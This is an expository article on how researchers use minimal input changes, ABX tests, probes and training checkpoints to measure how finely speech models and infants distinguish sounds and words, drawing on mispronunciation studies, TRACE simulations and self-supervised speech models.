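# Small changes to the input as a test of how finely AI systems distinguish concepts

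## What a small change to the input can reveal

In a perturbation test, a researcher slightly changes the input to an AI system and measures how much its internal state or output changes, to find out how finely the system distinguishes concepts. The change may be one speech sound, one word in a sentence or one detail of a photograph. If the internal state shifts clearly when "ball" becomes "gall", the system has registered a difference between the two words. If it hardly shifts, the two words may be effectively identical in the rest of the system's processing. The output alone is a poor guide to these distinctions, because a captioning program that writes "a dog on a lawn" under a photograph may or may not distinguish between breeds internally.

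"Ball" and "gall" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one unit. Here the unit is a segment, a single consonant or vowel.

### Representations, distances and probes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through a series of processing stages called layers. The input, such as a recording, a picture or a sentence, is encoded as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (values set during training), sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called the layer's activations, go to the next layer. A *representation* is the full list of activations that a model produces for one input at one layer.

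Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often hundreds or thousands. A model has one representation of an input at each layer. Two inputs that are close together in an early layer may be far apart in a later one, so a finding about what a model distinguishes applies only to the layer where it was measured.

An *embedding* is a single vector that represents a whole word, sentence or image. This is convenient for speech, because recordings of the same word vary in length. In *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021) used a network that compresses a recording of any length into 130 numbers. A second part of the network then has to rebuild a different recording of the same word from those numbers. Training on many such pairs pushes the network to keep what two recordings of "apple" have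 in common, although the training includes no explicit information that words consist of separate sounds.

The usual measure of how alike two vectors u and v are is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of about 0.71, while (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 1, because the measure ignores length. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, though some researchers use the angle between the vectors instead. Below, d(u, v) stands for whichever distance the researcher has chosen. These distances have no natural unit. A value of 0.06 may be large in one model and negligible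 in another, so a single distance is hard to interpret on its own.

Distance also combines all the dimensions into a single number. To look for one distinction, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes representations as its input. They might train it on the vectors of a thousand recorded words, half beginning with "b" and half with "g", and then check whether it sorts new words correctly. Success shows that the representations contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed on a difference so small, compared with everything else in the vector, that it barely affects the overall distance.

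The last tool is the *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model from a given point in its training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can run the same test on the model after a thousand training steps, after ten thousand, and so on.

### Two ways to get a distinction wrong

*Specificity* is how small a difference can be when a system still represents two inputs differently, counting only differences that change the concept. A system can err by representing different concepts as the same, or by separating inputs that express the same concept.

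If a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face stays locked after the owner gets a haircut, it shows *over-sensitivity*, which means that a change to the input leaves the concept the same but alters the representation or output as if the concept had changed. If the phone unlocks for the owner's brother, it shows *over-invariance*, which means that the representation or output stays almost the same even though the change to the input altered the concept.

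A test that measures only whether a system separates different things, or only whether it recognizes different instances of the same thing, will eventually give a useless system a high score. A phone that never unlocks keeps out every stranger, and one that unlocks for everyone always admits its owner. A speech model that placed every recording far from all the others in its representation space would separate "ball" from "gall" perfectly, but it would also separate recordings of "ball" from each other, so it would have nothing that corresponds to the word.

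In speech, it is hard to balance noticing small differences against ignoring them, because pitch, speaking rate and accent all change how a word sounds. Cychosz, Mahr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preschoolers rely on rich speech representations to process variable speech* that, in absolute acoustic terms, this variation can be nearly as large as the variation that separates one word from another. Some insensitivity helps, since a child who took every variant of "toy" for a new word would learn many duplicates. But a child who can't tell "buck" from "puck" is less likely to connect the new word with a new object.

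### Three kinds of evidence

Perturbation tests show whether a system's representation changes when the input crosses a distinction. Discrimination tasks show whether the two sides can be told apart. The training history shows when the distinction arose and from what data.

In a perturbation test, the researcher needs something to compare the movement with. The comparison comes from a *matched control*, an edit of the same size that keeps the concept. Dividing one movement by the other gives a ratio:

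R = (distance moved by a concept-changing edit) / (distance moved by a matched control)

If R is well above 1, the representation moves further when the concept changes than when it stays the same, as it should. If R is close to 1, both edits move the representation about equally. Both distances could be large (over-sensitivity) or tiny (over-invariance), so careful researchers report them alongside the ratio. R also depends heavily on the control. When the concept-changing edit replaces more of the input than the control does, the larger edit alone raises R.

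A *discrimination task* requires a system to tell two inputs or categories apart, and the researcher scores each answer right or wrong. The standard version for speech models is the *ABX test*. It uses triples of recordings. In each, a and x belong to the same category, say two recordings of "right", and b belongs to another, say a recording of "light". The answer is correct if x lies closer to a than to b. Over a whole set of triples,

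ABX score = (number of triples in which d(a, x) < d(b, x)) / (number of all triples)

A representation that carries no information about the contrast will put a closer half the time and b closer the other half, so chance is 50%. Many papers give the error rate instead, which is 100% minus the score. Matusevych and colleagues chose the test partly because it lets them compare words that differ in a single sound, and partly because absolute distances do not affect it. Multiplying every distance in a model by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the test can compare models whose spaces have quite different scales. However, the score does not show how far apart the categories are.

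Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, has an older measure of fineness called the *just-noticeable difference*. This is the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer detects on an agreed share of trials, often 75% where guessing would give 50%. It can be measured for a model by increasing an edit in small steps and noting the size at which the ABX score passes 75%. This works best when the input varies continuously, as with pitch, brightness, or a synthetic consonant that shifts gradually from "b" to "g". Words in a sentence have no such intermediate steps. A small just-noticeable difference also does not imply high specificity, because the detected difference may be irrelevant to the concept. For example, a listener can notice a slight rise in pitch and still hear the same word.

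A model's *training history* is the data it learned from and the changes in its representations from checkpoint to checkpoint. It can show that a distinction appeared late, vanished, or depended on a particular kind of data. Researchers can also compare models that differ only in their training data. When Matusevych and colleagues replaced a tenth of a model's Japanese training speech with English, its error on word pairs such as "rock" and "lock" fell from 25.5% to 18.6%. A perturbation test or discrimination task on the finished model could not have identified the cause of this difference.

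### When the measures disagree

The perturbation test and the ABX test can disagree even though both use the same distances, as an invented example with three recordings shows.

| Pair of recordings | Distance |
|---|---|
| "ball" (speaker 1) and "ball" (speaker 2) | 0.10 |
| "ball" (speaker 1) and "gall" (speaker 1) | 0.06 |
| "gall" (speaker 1) and "ball" (speaker 2) | 0.13 |

For the ABX test, let x be "ball" from speaker 2, a be "ball" from speaker 1 and b be "gall" from speaker 1. Then d(a, x) is 0.10 and d(b, x) is 0.13. The recording of the same word is closer to x, so the answer is correct.

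When the starting input is speaker 1 saying "ball", changing the word moves the representation by 0.06, and changing the speaker but keeping the word moves it by 0.10. The ratio R is therefore 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6, so by this measure the model's representation is more sensitive to who is speaking than to what the person says. This is a harsh control because a new speaker alters the entire recording, while a new consonant alters only its beginning. A control edit closer in size to the consonant change might well have given a higher R.

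The geometry explains the disagreement. Suppose, to simplify, that ordinary straight-line distance applies, that a change of speaker moves the point in one direction, and that a change of consonant moves it in another direction at right angles to the first. By Pythagoras' theorem,

d(b, x)² = d(a, b)² + d(a, x)²

and the left-hand side exceeds d(a, x)² however small d(a, b) may be. The ABX answer then comes out correct even if the consonant shifts the representation by a hair's breadth, until random variation between recordings grows large enough to swamp the shift. A probe would probably succeed here too, because it can learn to weigh the direction of the consonant and disregard that of the speaker.

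The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the two recordings of "ball" are still 0.10 apart, but speaker 1's "gall" is 0.12 from that speaker's "ball" and 0.08 from the other speaker's, R rises to 1.2. That looks better, but the ABX answer is wrong because x is now closer to "gall" (0.08) than to "ball" (0.10). A representation can therefore score well on ABX even if it hardly moves, and it can move a lot but still sort words badly across speakers.

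### The one-sound test in infants

The method of changing a single sound in a word to see whether it has an effect comes from research on infants. Because infants cannot report what they have heard, psychologists measure where the infants look and for how long.

*Infants listen for more phonetic detail in speech perception than in word-learning* (Stager and Werker, 1997) reported the puzzle that set off much of this work. Infants of four to six months discriminate fine phonetic differences in their own language and in unfamiliar ones, and over the first year they narrow this ability to the contrasts their own language uses. Yet 14-month-olds seemed not to use it when learning words. They watched a film of a moving object while a voice repeated an invented word such as "dih". Once they grew bored and looked less, the voice switched to "bih". If they had noticed the change, they should have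 looked longer again, but they did not. Infants of eight months did notice under the same conditions, and so did 14-month-olds when the screen showed a checkerboard, which gave them nothing to name.

So the older infants could hear the difference, but they failed to use it when there was an object to name. Stager and Werker argued that learning a word's meaning takes up so much of a 14-month-old's limited capacity that little attention remains for phonetic detail. Stager told the University of British Columbia's news service that "they're storing less than we thought" (UBC, 1997).

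14-month-olds did better in later experiments. Quam and Swingley, in *A Protracted Developmental Trajectory for English-Learning Children's Detection of Consonant Mispronunciations*, review several in which infants succeeded once the researchers made it clearer that the new sound was a name, or made the task easier in some other way. In one series, the infants learned similar-sounding words when they heard them in 18 different voices, though they typically fail when they hear only one. The irrelevant variation in voice apparently helped them identify which part of the sound mattered to the word.

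Swingley and Aslin (2002), in *Lexical Neighborhoods and the Word-Form Representations of 14-Month-Olds*, asked whether the trouble came from the infants' age or from the words being new to them. They tested 50 infants aged 14 and 15 months on six words that infants commonly know, including "ball", "dog" and "baby". On each trial the infant saw two pictures, and after three seconds a voice asked, for instance, "Where's the ball?" or "Where's the gall?" Coders used frame-by-frame video to measure the share of looking time that went to the named picture, where 50% would mean no recognition. Infants who heard both correct names and close mispronunciations such as "gall" looked at the right picture 60.2% of the time after the correct name and 53.4% after the mispronunciation.

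The drop shows that the infants had stored the word's first sound in enough detail for a wrong one to affect their response. The 53.4% figure is still slightly above half, which shows that they took "gall" to mean the ball anyway. Their response was graded, much like a representation that has moved slightly from its original position, and a right-or-wrong score would have hidden this.

The experiment also tested an explanation of where such detail comes from. According to a popular hypothesis, infants store words vaguely until they learn similar-sounding ones, such as "ball" and "doll", and have to tell them apart. Swingley and Aslin found no support for this, since mispronunciations disturbed infants just as much when they knew no similar-sounding word. However, four of the six words had a changed consonant and only two a changed vowel. To address this weakness, Mani and Plunkett (2007),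 in *Phonological specificity of vowels and consonants in early lexical representations*, used more words and paired each picture with another whose name began with the same consonant ("ball" with "bed"), so that infants had to attend to the vowel. Infants at 15, 18 and 24 months were about as sensitive to vowels as to consonants.

Researchers took longer to establish whether a bigger change has a bigger effect. Phoneticians describe a consonant by features: the place in the mouth where the speaker obstructs the air, whether the vocal folds vibrate (voicing), and the manner of the obstruction, such as a complete stop or a hiss. In a 2008 study that Quam and Swingley describe, White and Morgan changed "shoe" by one feature ("foo"), two ("voo") or three ("goo"), and 19-month-olds looked less at the shoe the more features had changed. Swingley and Aslin had found no such effect at 14 and 15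 months, when "mog" disturbed recognition of "dog" no more than the smaller change "tog" did. The studies' designs also differed, which may matter. White and Morgan showed the shoe next to an object the infants did not know, so the infants could match a strange word to that object. Swingley and Aslin showed two familiar things, and an infant who hears "mog" while looking at a dog and a baby has little reason to choose the baby.

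Von Holzen and Bergmann (2021), in *The Development of Infants' Responses to Mispronunciations*, pooled 32 papers on the effect, all with infants under 31 months. They expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. Looking at the correct picture had an effect size of 0.92 after a correct name and 0.25 after a mispronounced one. Sensitivity to the mispronunciation, measured as the difference between the two conditions, had an effect size of 0.61. As in the early studies, infants noticed the wrong sound but still accepted the word. The effect size for looking at the correct picture dropped by about 0.40 with each altered feature. However, that slope counts a correct pronunciation as zero altered features, and 99 of the 121 sets of results for mispronunciations involved only one, so much of the drop probably reflects the difference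 between a correct pronunciation and one with a single altered feature.

Von Holzen and Bergmann found no reliable change in sensitivity to mispronunciation with age, which they took as support for the view that infants store words in detail from the start of the second year. They estimated a rise of 0.012 in effect size per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.038. The upper end of that interval would add almost half a standard deviation over a year, so the data do not exclude a sizeable improvement. There is less evidence on vocabulary. Only 13 of the papers had analysed it, and the pooled correlations are with recognition of the picture, not sensitivity to the error. Infants who understood more words were slightly better at recognising correctly pronounced names (a correlation of 0.14). For mispronounced names the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

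The flat line, which suggests that infants' sensitivity to mispronunciations does not change with age, may be misleading. The typical study had 24 infants, enough to detect an effect of this size only about half the time, and the spread of results suggested that successful studies were more likely to be published. Sensitivity seemed to grow with age in studies that analysed two seconds of looking or less after the word, but it stayed flat or fell in studies with longer windows, which researchers tended to use for younger infants. Beech and Swingley (2023), in *Very Young Infants' Sensitivity to Consonant Mispronunciations in Word Recognition*, also note that only one of the 32 papers included infants under 12 months. In their own preliminary results from 78 infants, those aged six to eight months showed no sign of recognising the words, so their lack of response to mispronunciations does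 not show whether they could detect them. Infants aged nine to 11 months recognised the words and showed a marginal effect of mispronunciation, and the effect was clear only at 12 to 14 months.

Vocabulary may start to matter later. Cychosz and colleagues cite studies in which children between two and nearly four years old were less likely to accept a mispronounced name for a familiar thing if they had larger vocabularies. To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of sound quality, they compared preschoolers with typical hearing to preschoolers who hear through cochlear implants, which stimulate the inner ear electrically and pass on a coarser signal. They matched the groups for vocabulary and years of hearing experience. In both groups, children who knew more words recognised correctly pronounced names faster. But the children with implants were less sensitive to a change such as "soup"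 to "shoup", which suggests that a large vocabulary did not make up for the missing detail in what they heard.

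## One changed sound in a spoken word

White and Morgan's 19-month-olds may have given a graded response because they had stored "shoe" in fine detail, so a worse match produced a weaker response. Mayor and Plunkett (2012) examined this explanation in *Going with TRACE beyond Infant Mispronunciation Studies*, using TRACE, a computer model of word recognition whose stored words can be inspected. TRACE stores every word in full detail, but it gave no graded response until Mayor and Plunkett changed how strongly its words or its sounds compete with each other.

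### Competition between words in TRACE

McClelland and Elman designed TRACE in 1986 as a model of adult listeners. They set its connections by hand, so it does not learn. Units in the first layer respond to acoustic features such as voicing. Each unit in the second layer stands for a phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words), and each unit in the third stands for a word. When the input begins with "b", the matching features activate the "b" unit, which activates the units for "ball", "book" and other words that start with it. Word units pass some activation back to their phonemes. Active phoneme units also inhibit each other, as do active word units, so the best match gradually suppresses the others.

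Mayor and Plunkett gave the model a vocabulary of 131 words that at least half of British infants understand at 18 months. They then presented 11 of White and Morgan's words in four versions each, such as "ball", "gall" (one feature changed), "kall" (two) and "sall" (three). To convert the activation a of a word unit into a share of looking time, they used a standard rule for choices between two options:

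share of looking at the target = e^(k·a_target) / (e^(k·a_target) + e^(k·a_distractor))

They set the constant k to 2. The second picture, the distractor, showed an object that the infants could not name, so its activation was zero. If the target's activation is also zero, the formula gives 50% of looking time to the target. If the target's activation is 0.5, the formula gives it about 73%.

At TRACE's standard settings, looking was longer after three-feature changes than after smaller ones. The cause was the vocabulary. A wrong consonant makes the target a poorer match, but it also determines which other words begin like the input. On average, 7.7 words in the infant vocabulary began like the one-feature versions, 11.7 like the two-feature versions and only 4.4 like the three-feature versions. An 18-month-old knows hardly any words that begin like "zeys", the three-feature version of "keys",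 so few competing words inhibit "keys" and it stays fairly active.

Mayor and Plunkett found two ways to obtain the graded response. The first was to reduce inhibition between words to 0.0001, a three-hundredth of the value common in simulations of adults. Looking then fell with each additional changed feature, but when inhibition was only slightly stronger, at 0.001, words with three changed features activated their targets more than words with two. The second was to remove inhibition between phonemes, which gave a clearer result. The target's loss of activation then correlated with the distance between the right and wrong consonants in TRACE's own feature space (a correlation of 0.75). With weak inhibition between words, the same correlation was not statistically significant.

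An earlier experiment by Mani and Plunkett provides some independent evidence that words compete only weakly at this age. In that experiment, 24-month-olds looked less at the target when many words they knew began the same way, but 18-month-olds did not. If competition does grow between these ages, the graded response to White and Morgan's words should weaken by 24 months, which new experiments with infants could test. Mayor and Plunkett also consider whether the imbalance between the groups of competitors is an artefact, since parents underestimate how many words their children know. They doubt that better counts would remove it. In a detailed record of one child's speech at 30 months, almost twice as many words began with "b" as with "p".

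None of these changes altered the stored words. TRACE specifies every vowel and consonant fully on the same seven features (Mayor and Plunkett, 2014, *Infant word recognition*), so the version with a flat response and the version with a graded response stored the same information about how "ball" sounds. A recogniser's response may not show all the detail it has stored if other words interfere before it responds.

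### Preferring a word to a nonword

TRACE cannot show whether such detail would emerge from listening, because its designers supplied the phonemes. Newer models learn from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting parts of the sound they have not yet received. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews such models and the tests used on them. One test, the *spot-the-word test*, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a real word, such as "camp", than to a matched nonword, such as "pamp".

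Lavechin and colleagues used it on STELA, a speech language model, which means that it predicts upcoming speech in the way a text model predicts upcoming words. A first network turns the recording into a series of representations, one for each short stretch of time. A grouping algorithm then sorts these into clusters and replaces each representation with the number of its cluster. A second network learns to predict the next number from the preceding ones. For a recording that yields the numbers u₁ to uₙ, the probability is

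P(u₁, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

where P(u₂ | u₁) is the probability of the second number given the first. The model passes a trial if the product is larger for "camp" than for "pamp", and guessing would give 50%. The researchers took the real words from STELA's training data, matched each nonword to its partner in syllables and in the order of sounds that the language allows, and used a speech synthesiser to produce both in several voices.

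A model that had never encountered "camp" could pass an ABX test on the same pair, much as someone who speaks no English can hear the difference. To pass spot-the-word, a model must also be familiar with one of the two forms. After its longest training, STELA scored over 81% on an ABX test of sounds in its training language but just under 63% on spot-the-word.

The lower figure could mean that STELA represents words vaguely, but there are two other possible explanations. The clustering may put two different sounds into one group, so that the second network receives the same input for both. Or the distinction may survive, but the word may be too rare in training for the model to give it a higher probability than the non-word. STELA did tend to score better on more common words. An ABX test on the same words, before and after clustering, could separate these explanations, which a spot-the-word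 error alone cannot do.

Two benchmarks based on children's vocabulary show how much a test's fineness depends on what it compares. BabySLM includes a spot-the-word test that pairs words young children are likely to encounter with nonwords. CDI-Lextest takes words from the Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child knows, and measures how well a model's representations group recordings of the same word together and separate them from recordings of other words. Most pairs of these words differ in several sounds, as "dog" and "banana" do, so a model could separate them by length and vowels alone and still treat "ball" and "gall" as the same. BabySLM's nonwords resemble their partners more closely, so success there usually requires finer detail. But BabySLM does not directly test whether different recordings of a word end up close together,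 so a model can score low on it and high on CDI-Lextest.

### Confusion without a stored vocabulary

Second-language learners confuse words that native speakers distinguish, and researchers often attribute this to how vaguely learners store the words. Matusevych and colleagues asked whether imprecise hearing alone could explain the confusion. Their network stores no list of words, so vaguely stored words could not be the cause of any confusion it shows.

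They first checked that the network behaved like Japanese learners of English on words that differ only in "r" and "l", such as "right" and "light". In an earlier study by MacKain and colleagues, beginners distinguished "rock" from "lock" hardly better than chance, while advanced learners did almost as well as native speakers. The network's error was already lower when a tenth of its training speech was English, and it fell further as that share grew. When the training speech contained equal amounts of Japanese and English, the error was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of a network trained only on English.

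The more revealing simulation concerned an experiment by Cook and colleagues, in which native English speakers learning Russian heard a word such as "moloko" (milk), then saw an English word such as "hammer" and judged whether it was a correct translation. The Russian for "hammer" is "molotok", which differs from "moloko" by two sounds. Learners made more errors than native speakers, especially when the two Russian words were similar. Cook and colleagues concluded that learners store foreign words in a "fuzzy" form. Difficulty with particular sounds seemed an unlikely cause, because "moloko" and "molotok" contain no sound contrast that is hard for English speakers.

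The networks cannot translate, so Matusevych and colleagues gave them ABX tests with Russian words that differed by one, two, three or four sounds. Networks with less Russian in their training made more errors, and the gap was widest for words that differed by a single sound. Humans showed the same pattern. Difficulty with particular sounds did not explain it. Only one of the 29 sound contrasts in the one-sound pairs does not distinguish words in English, and leaving it out hardly changed the results.

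This shows that perception alone can produce such a pattern, but not that it does so in people. Matusevych and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much each cause contributes, and acknowledge that their network may have learned some sound categories without labels. The people also had to match a spoken word to the translation of a written one, while the network compared two recordings. Even so, the simulation makes it risky to infer from a high rate of confusion that words are stored vaguely, just as TRACE makes it risky to infer this from a flat response.

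### Close compared with what?

Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, tested whether words are closer together in a speech model when they sound alike or when they have similar meanings. They compared near-homophones such as "dog" and "dig" with synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy". To select near-homophones, they counted how many sounds one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, and divided by the number of sounds in the longer word. Pairs with a result of 0.4 or less qualified. "Dog" and "dig" differ in one sound out of three, which gives 0.33. The less similar pair "bread" and "braids" also qualifies, at exactly 0.4.

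Researchers tested six models that had learned from unlabelled recordings. In every layer of every model, the representations of near-homophones were more similar than those of synonyms, which were more similar than those of random pairs. The order stayed the same when each pair combined an English word with one from another language, and when all recordings came from a single speaker. This is not surprising, because the models had learned to predict sound. In these models, replacing a vowel in a word typically changes its representation less than replacing the word with a synonym, even though the new vowel changes the meaning and the synonym largely keeps it.

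The synonym is a poor matched control, however, because it changes nearly every sound. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models detect a single changed sound. Choi and colleagues also found that when they fed whole sentences into a model and then cut out the part of the representation for each word, nearly all pairs of words had a cosine similarity close to 1, including random pairs. Yet other researchers had extracted the identity of words from representations obtained this way, so high similarity does not mean that this information is missing. For this reason, Choi and colleagues mostly ran the models on isolated words and subtracted the similarity of random pairs from every score.

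Discrimination tasks can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model appear to represent meaning when it does not. Speech models had scored over 99% at classifying what a speaker wants from a spoken command, a task that seems to require some grasp of meaning. Choi and colleagues replaced each command with counts of how often each word occurred in it, and trained a simple decision tree on those counts. The tree scored 100% on the usual version of the task, so recognising which words occur was enough to do it.

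Training on pictures might change how much a speech model's embeddings reflect sound and how much they reflect meaning. A *visually grounded* speech model has one network for speech and another for images, and training moves the embedding of a spoken description closer to that of its matching photograph. "Dog" and "puppy" tend to accompany similar photographs, so this training could bring their embeddings together even though the words sound different. Räsänen describes an early model of this kind by Harwath and colleagues, trained on 111,400 spoken descriptions. In it, different recordings of the same word tended to form clusters, and the speech network's activity matched the image most closely during words for visible things. But this clustering doesn't show whether the nearest cluster to "dog" is "puppy" or "dig".

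### Which sound changes, and where

When one sound in a word changes, how far the representation moves may depend on the kind of change. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a network that reads a word as a series of phoneme symbols and reproduces it. The network learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words without error, and it also repeated 97.25% of a set of invented words correctly. Its input contained no audio, so anything it learned about the similarity of sounds had to come from how English combines them.

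The researchers fed the network each of 39 phonemes alone, recorded its state and measured the distances between the states. Vowels and consonants formed separate groups. The researchers then fitted a second model to predict these distances from phonetic features and find which features matter most. For consonants, a difference in manner of articulation predicted the largest distances, ahead of differences in place and voicing. For vowels, the most important feature was whether the sound is a diphthong, a vowel that glides from one quality to another, as in "boy". This suggests that replacing "b" with "m" (a change of manner) should usually move the state further than replacing it with "g" (place) or "p" (voicing).

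Dager and colleagues note that manner also separates consonants best for human listeners and dominates responses to speech in the auditory cortex. The network matches these results even though it never received sound, possibly because consonants with the same manner tend to occur in similar surroundings. English allows "bl" and "gl" at the start of a word, for example, but not "ml". White and Morgan's scale of one, two and three features gives each feature equal weight, but this finding suggests that a single change of manner might matter more than a single change of voicing.

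Because Dager and colleagues presented the phonemes alone, their distances do not show what happens later in a word. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied this in the same trained network in October 2026. The network reads "gum" and "mug" as the same three sounds, so its state must record each sound together with its position. For the sound at position i, they measured the change

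Δzᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁

where zᵢ is the state after the network has read i sounds. The change was largest for the first sound of a word and became smaller for later ones. Its direction shifted too. The same phoneme moved the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in almost unrelated directions at distant ones.

To test whether the network uses this arrangement, they took its state for one word, added a vector meant to replace a single sound at a given position, and checked whether the part of the network that produces the output now gave the altered word. The edit produced the intended nonword in 63% of cases when the vector only shrank with position, and in 72% when it also rotated, with the advantage concentrated at later positions. For edits that turned a nonword into a real word, the rates were 90% and 93%. All these results come from a single trained network. Recordings from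 electrodes on the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences also showed smaller changes at later positions, but there was too little data to test for the rotation.

These measurements limit how far one changed sound can move the network's state. Suppose that two words are identical up to position i and then differ. Just before the difference the network is in the same state for both, so just after it the distance between the two states is

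‖Δzᵢ(old sound) − Δzᵢ(new sound)‖ ≤ ‖Δzᵢ(old sound)‖ + ‖Δzᵢ(new sound)‖

Both terms on the right tend to be smaller late in the word, which limits how far apart the states can move. Yet the network repeats all its training words perfectly, including their final sounds. A change from "cup" to "cut" may therefore move the network's state less than a change from "cup" to "tup" and still be just as easy for the part that produces the output to distinguish. A matched control should alter the same position in the word, because comparing an edit at the start with one at the end mixes the effect of the sound with the effect of its position.

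### Differences that a recogniser can discard

Sometimes a representation loses a distinction between sounds because the task makes it unnecessary. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, found an example in English word endings. The regular plural ending is pronounced [z] after most voiced sounds, as in "dogs", [s] after most voiceless ones, as in "cats", and [ɪz] after hissing sounds such as "sh", as in "dishes". The ending that turns "run" into "runs" follows the same rule. A listener who has recognised "dog" and knows that one of these endings follows can predict its pronunciation.

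They began with Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model trained on 960 hours of unlabelled English audiobooks, which represents each 20-millisecond frame of sound with 768 numbers. On top of it they trained a "word probe", a linear map that reduces these to 32 numbers. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not output a category. Training pulls frames from the same word together and pushes frames from different words apart, by minimising

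loss = max(0, m + d(z, z⁺) − d(z, z⁻))

Here z is the 32-number version of one frame, z⁺ comes from another recording of the same word, z⁻ comes from a different word and d is the cosine distance. The loss is zero when z⁻ is farther from z than z⁺ is, by at least the margin m. Keeping information in the map's output therefore lowers the loss only if it helps separate words. A word's embedding is the average of z over all its frames.

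The researchers tested the endings with arithmetic on embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of "shirt" from that of "shirts" and added the difference to "cheese". If the difference captures the ending in a general form, the result should land near "cheeses". They ranked all 334,008 recorded words in the corpus by distance from this point and noted the rank of the nearest recording of the right word. A rank of 0 is best, and chance is about 94,000. The test covered 753 nouns and 52 verbs. It also included "false friends", pairs such as "though" and "those" that look like a word and its inflected form but are not.

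| Type of pair | Mean rank in Wav2Vec 2.0 | Mean rank in the word probe |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and plural | 6.7 | 1 |
| False friends of plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| Verb and inflected form | 37 | 7.9 |
| False friends of verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

In the original model, the arithmetic worked much less well for false friends, and often less well when the pronunciation of the ending changed. For example, adding the difference between "exist" and "exists", which ends in [s], to "daughter" gave a poor match for "daughters", which ends in [z]. These mismatches mattered far less in the word probe, where the difference between a word and its longer form was nearly the same whether the added sound was [s], [z] or [ɪz], and whether or not it was a real grammatical ending.

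English uses [s] and [z] to distinguish words like "base" and "bays", which differ in little else. To test whether the probe had merged such words, Gauthier and colleagues assembled 35 triples such as "bay", "bays" and "base", in which one longer word follows the rule for endings and the other breaks it. They added a difference vector from an ordinary pair, for instance "lip" and "lips", to "bay" and checked which longer word was closer. For most of the triples, the word that follows the rule was closer every time. The vector came from a word ending in [s] but led to "bays", which ends in [z], so the probe had not merged "bays" with "base". The ending transferred from word to word in the form that suits the preceding sound.

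One weakness of this test is that the rule-following word ends in [z] in all 35 triples, so the vectors might simply add a [z] to everything. The reverse test would need a word like "lips" beside another pronounced "lipz", which English sound patterns rule out. Gauthier and colleagues reply that the same vectors predict words ending in [s] and [ɪz] about as well as words ending in [z]. This only partly answers the concern, because the corpus contains no "lipz", and a vector that always added [z] could still land closest to "lips". The triples show that the probe distinguishes "bays" from "base", but they are weaker evidence that it has captured the rule itself.

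Even on this cautious reading, the result undermines the inference that a word is loosely specified if its vector barely moves. Changing the last sound of "lips" from [s] to [z] produces no other English word, so a recogniser that ignores the change still identifies the right one. The concept has not changed, so this is not over-invariance. The same change turns "base" into "bays", where ignoring it would be an error. A perturbation test that averages over many such changes would combine the two cases and could show low sensitivity in a model that handles both correctly.

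A better test would use the predictable case as the matched control. With a speech synthesiser, a researcher could produce "lipz" and compute

R = d(base, bays) / d(lips, lipz)

A recogniser that has discarded only the predictable difference should give a ratio well above 1. If it has lost the contrast between [s] and [z] altogether, both distances should be small and the ratio close to 1. The synthetic "lipz" contains a sequence that English forbids, which may shift the representation merely because it is strange. That would lower the ratio, so a high value would be convincing but a low one would be hard to interpret.

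## When speech models learn sounds and words

Researchers cannot tell from a ratio measured on a finished model how it learned to distinguish "base" from "bays". The model may have learned the sounds first and assembled words from them, in which case it should represent words about as precisely as sounds. Or it may have learned the rough outlines of whole words first and filled in detail later, which could leave its representations of rarer words vague. Researchers can look for which came first in a series of checkpoints saved during training.

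To trace it, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch conversation, news and reading aloud. The models had no transcripts. They learned by filling in hidden stretches of a recording, and what they had to fill in differed:

- Wav2Vec2 had to pick out the true content of the hidden stretch from a set of decoys.
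- First-round HuBERT had to predict a cluster number for each moment of the hidden stretch. The clusters came from simple measurements of the sound's spectrum.
- Second-round HuBERT did the same with clusters taken from the sixth layer of a finished first-round model.

There were two models of each type, with different random starting weights. The researchers measured nine kinds of structure in every layer, at every thousandth training step up to 100,000. For phones, syllables, words and parts of speech, they measured how well the representations formed clusters. The score for one item is

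s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to items of its own category and b its average distance to items of the nearest other category. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 means no structure. Before computing the score, the researchers projected the representations onto the directions that best separate the categories. Like a probe, the score therefore shows that a distinction is present but not how much it contributes to the overall distance.

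Another measure, an ABX test, reverses the one-sound test by using words that sound the same but differ in spelling and meaning, such as the Dutch "brigade" and its plural "brigaden". To pass, a model must use the surrounding words, or slight differences in pronunciation that the transcription leaves out.

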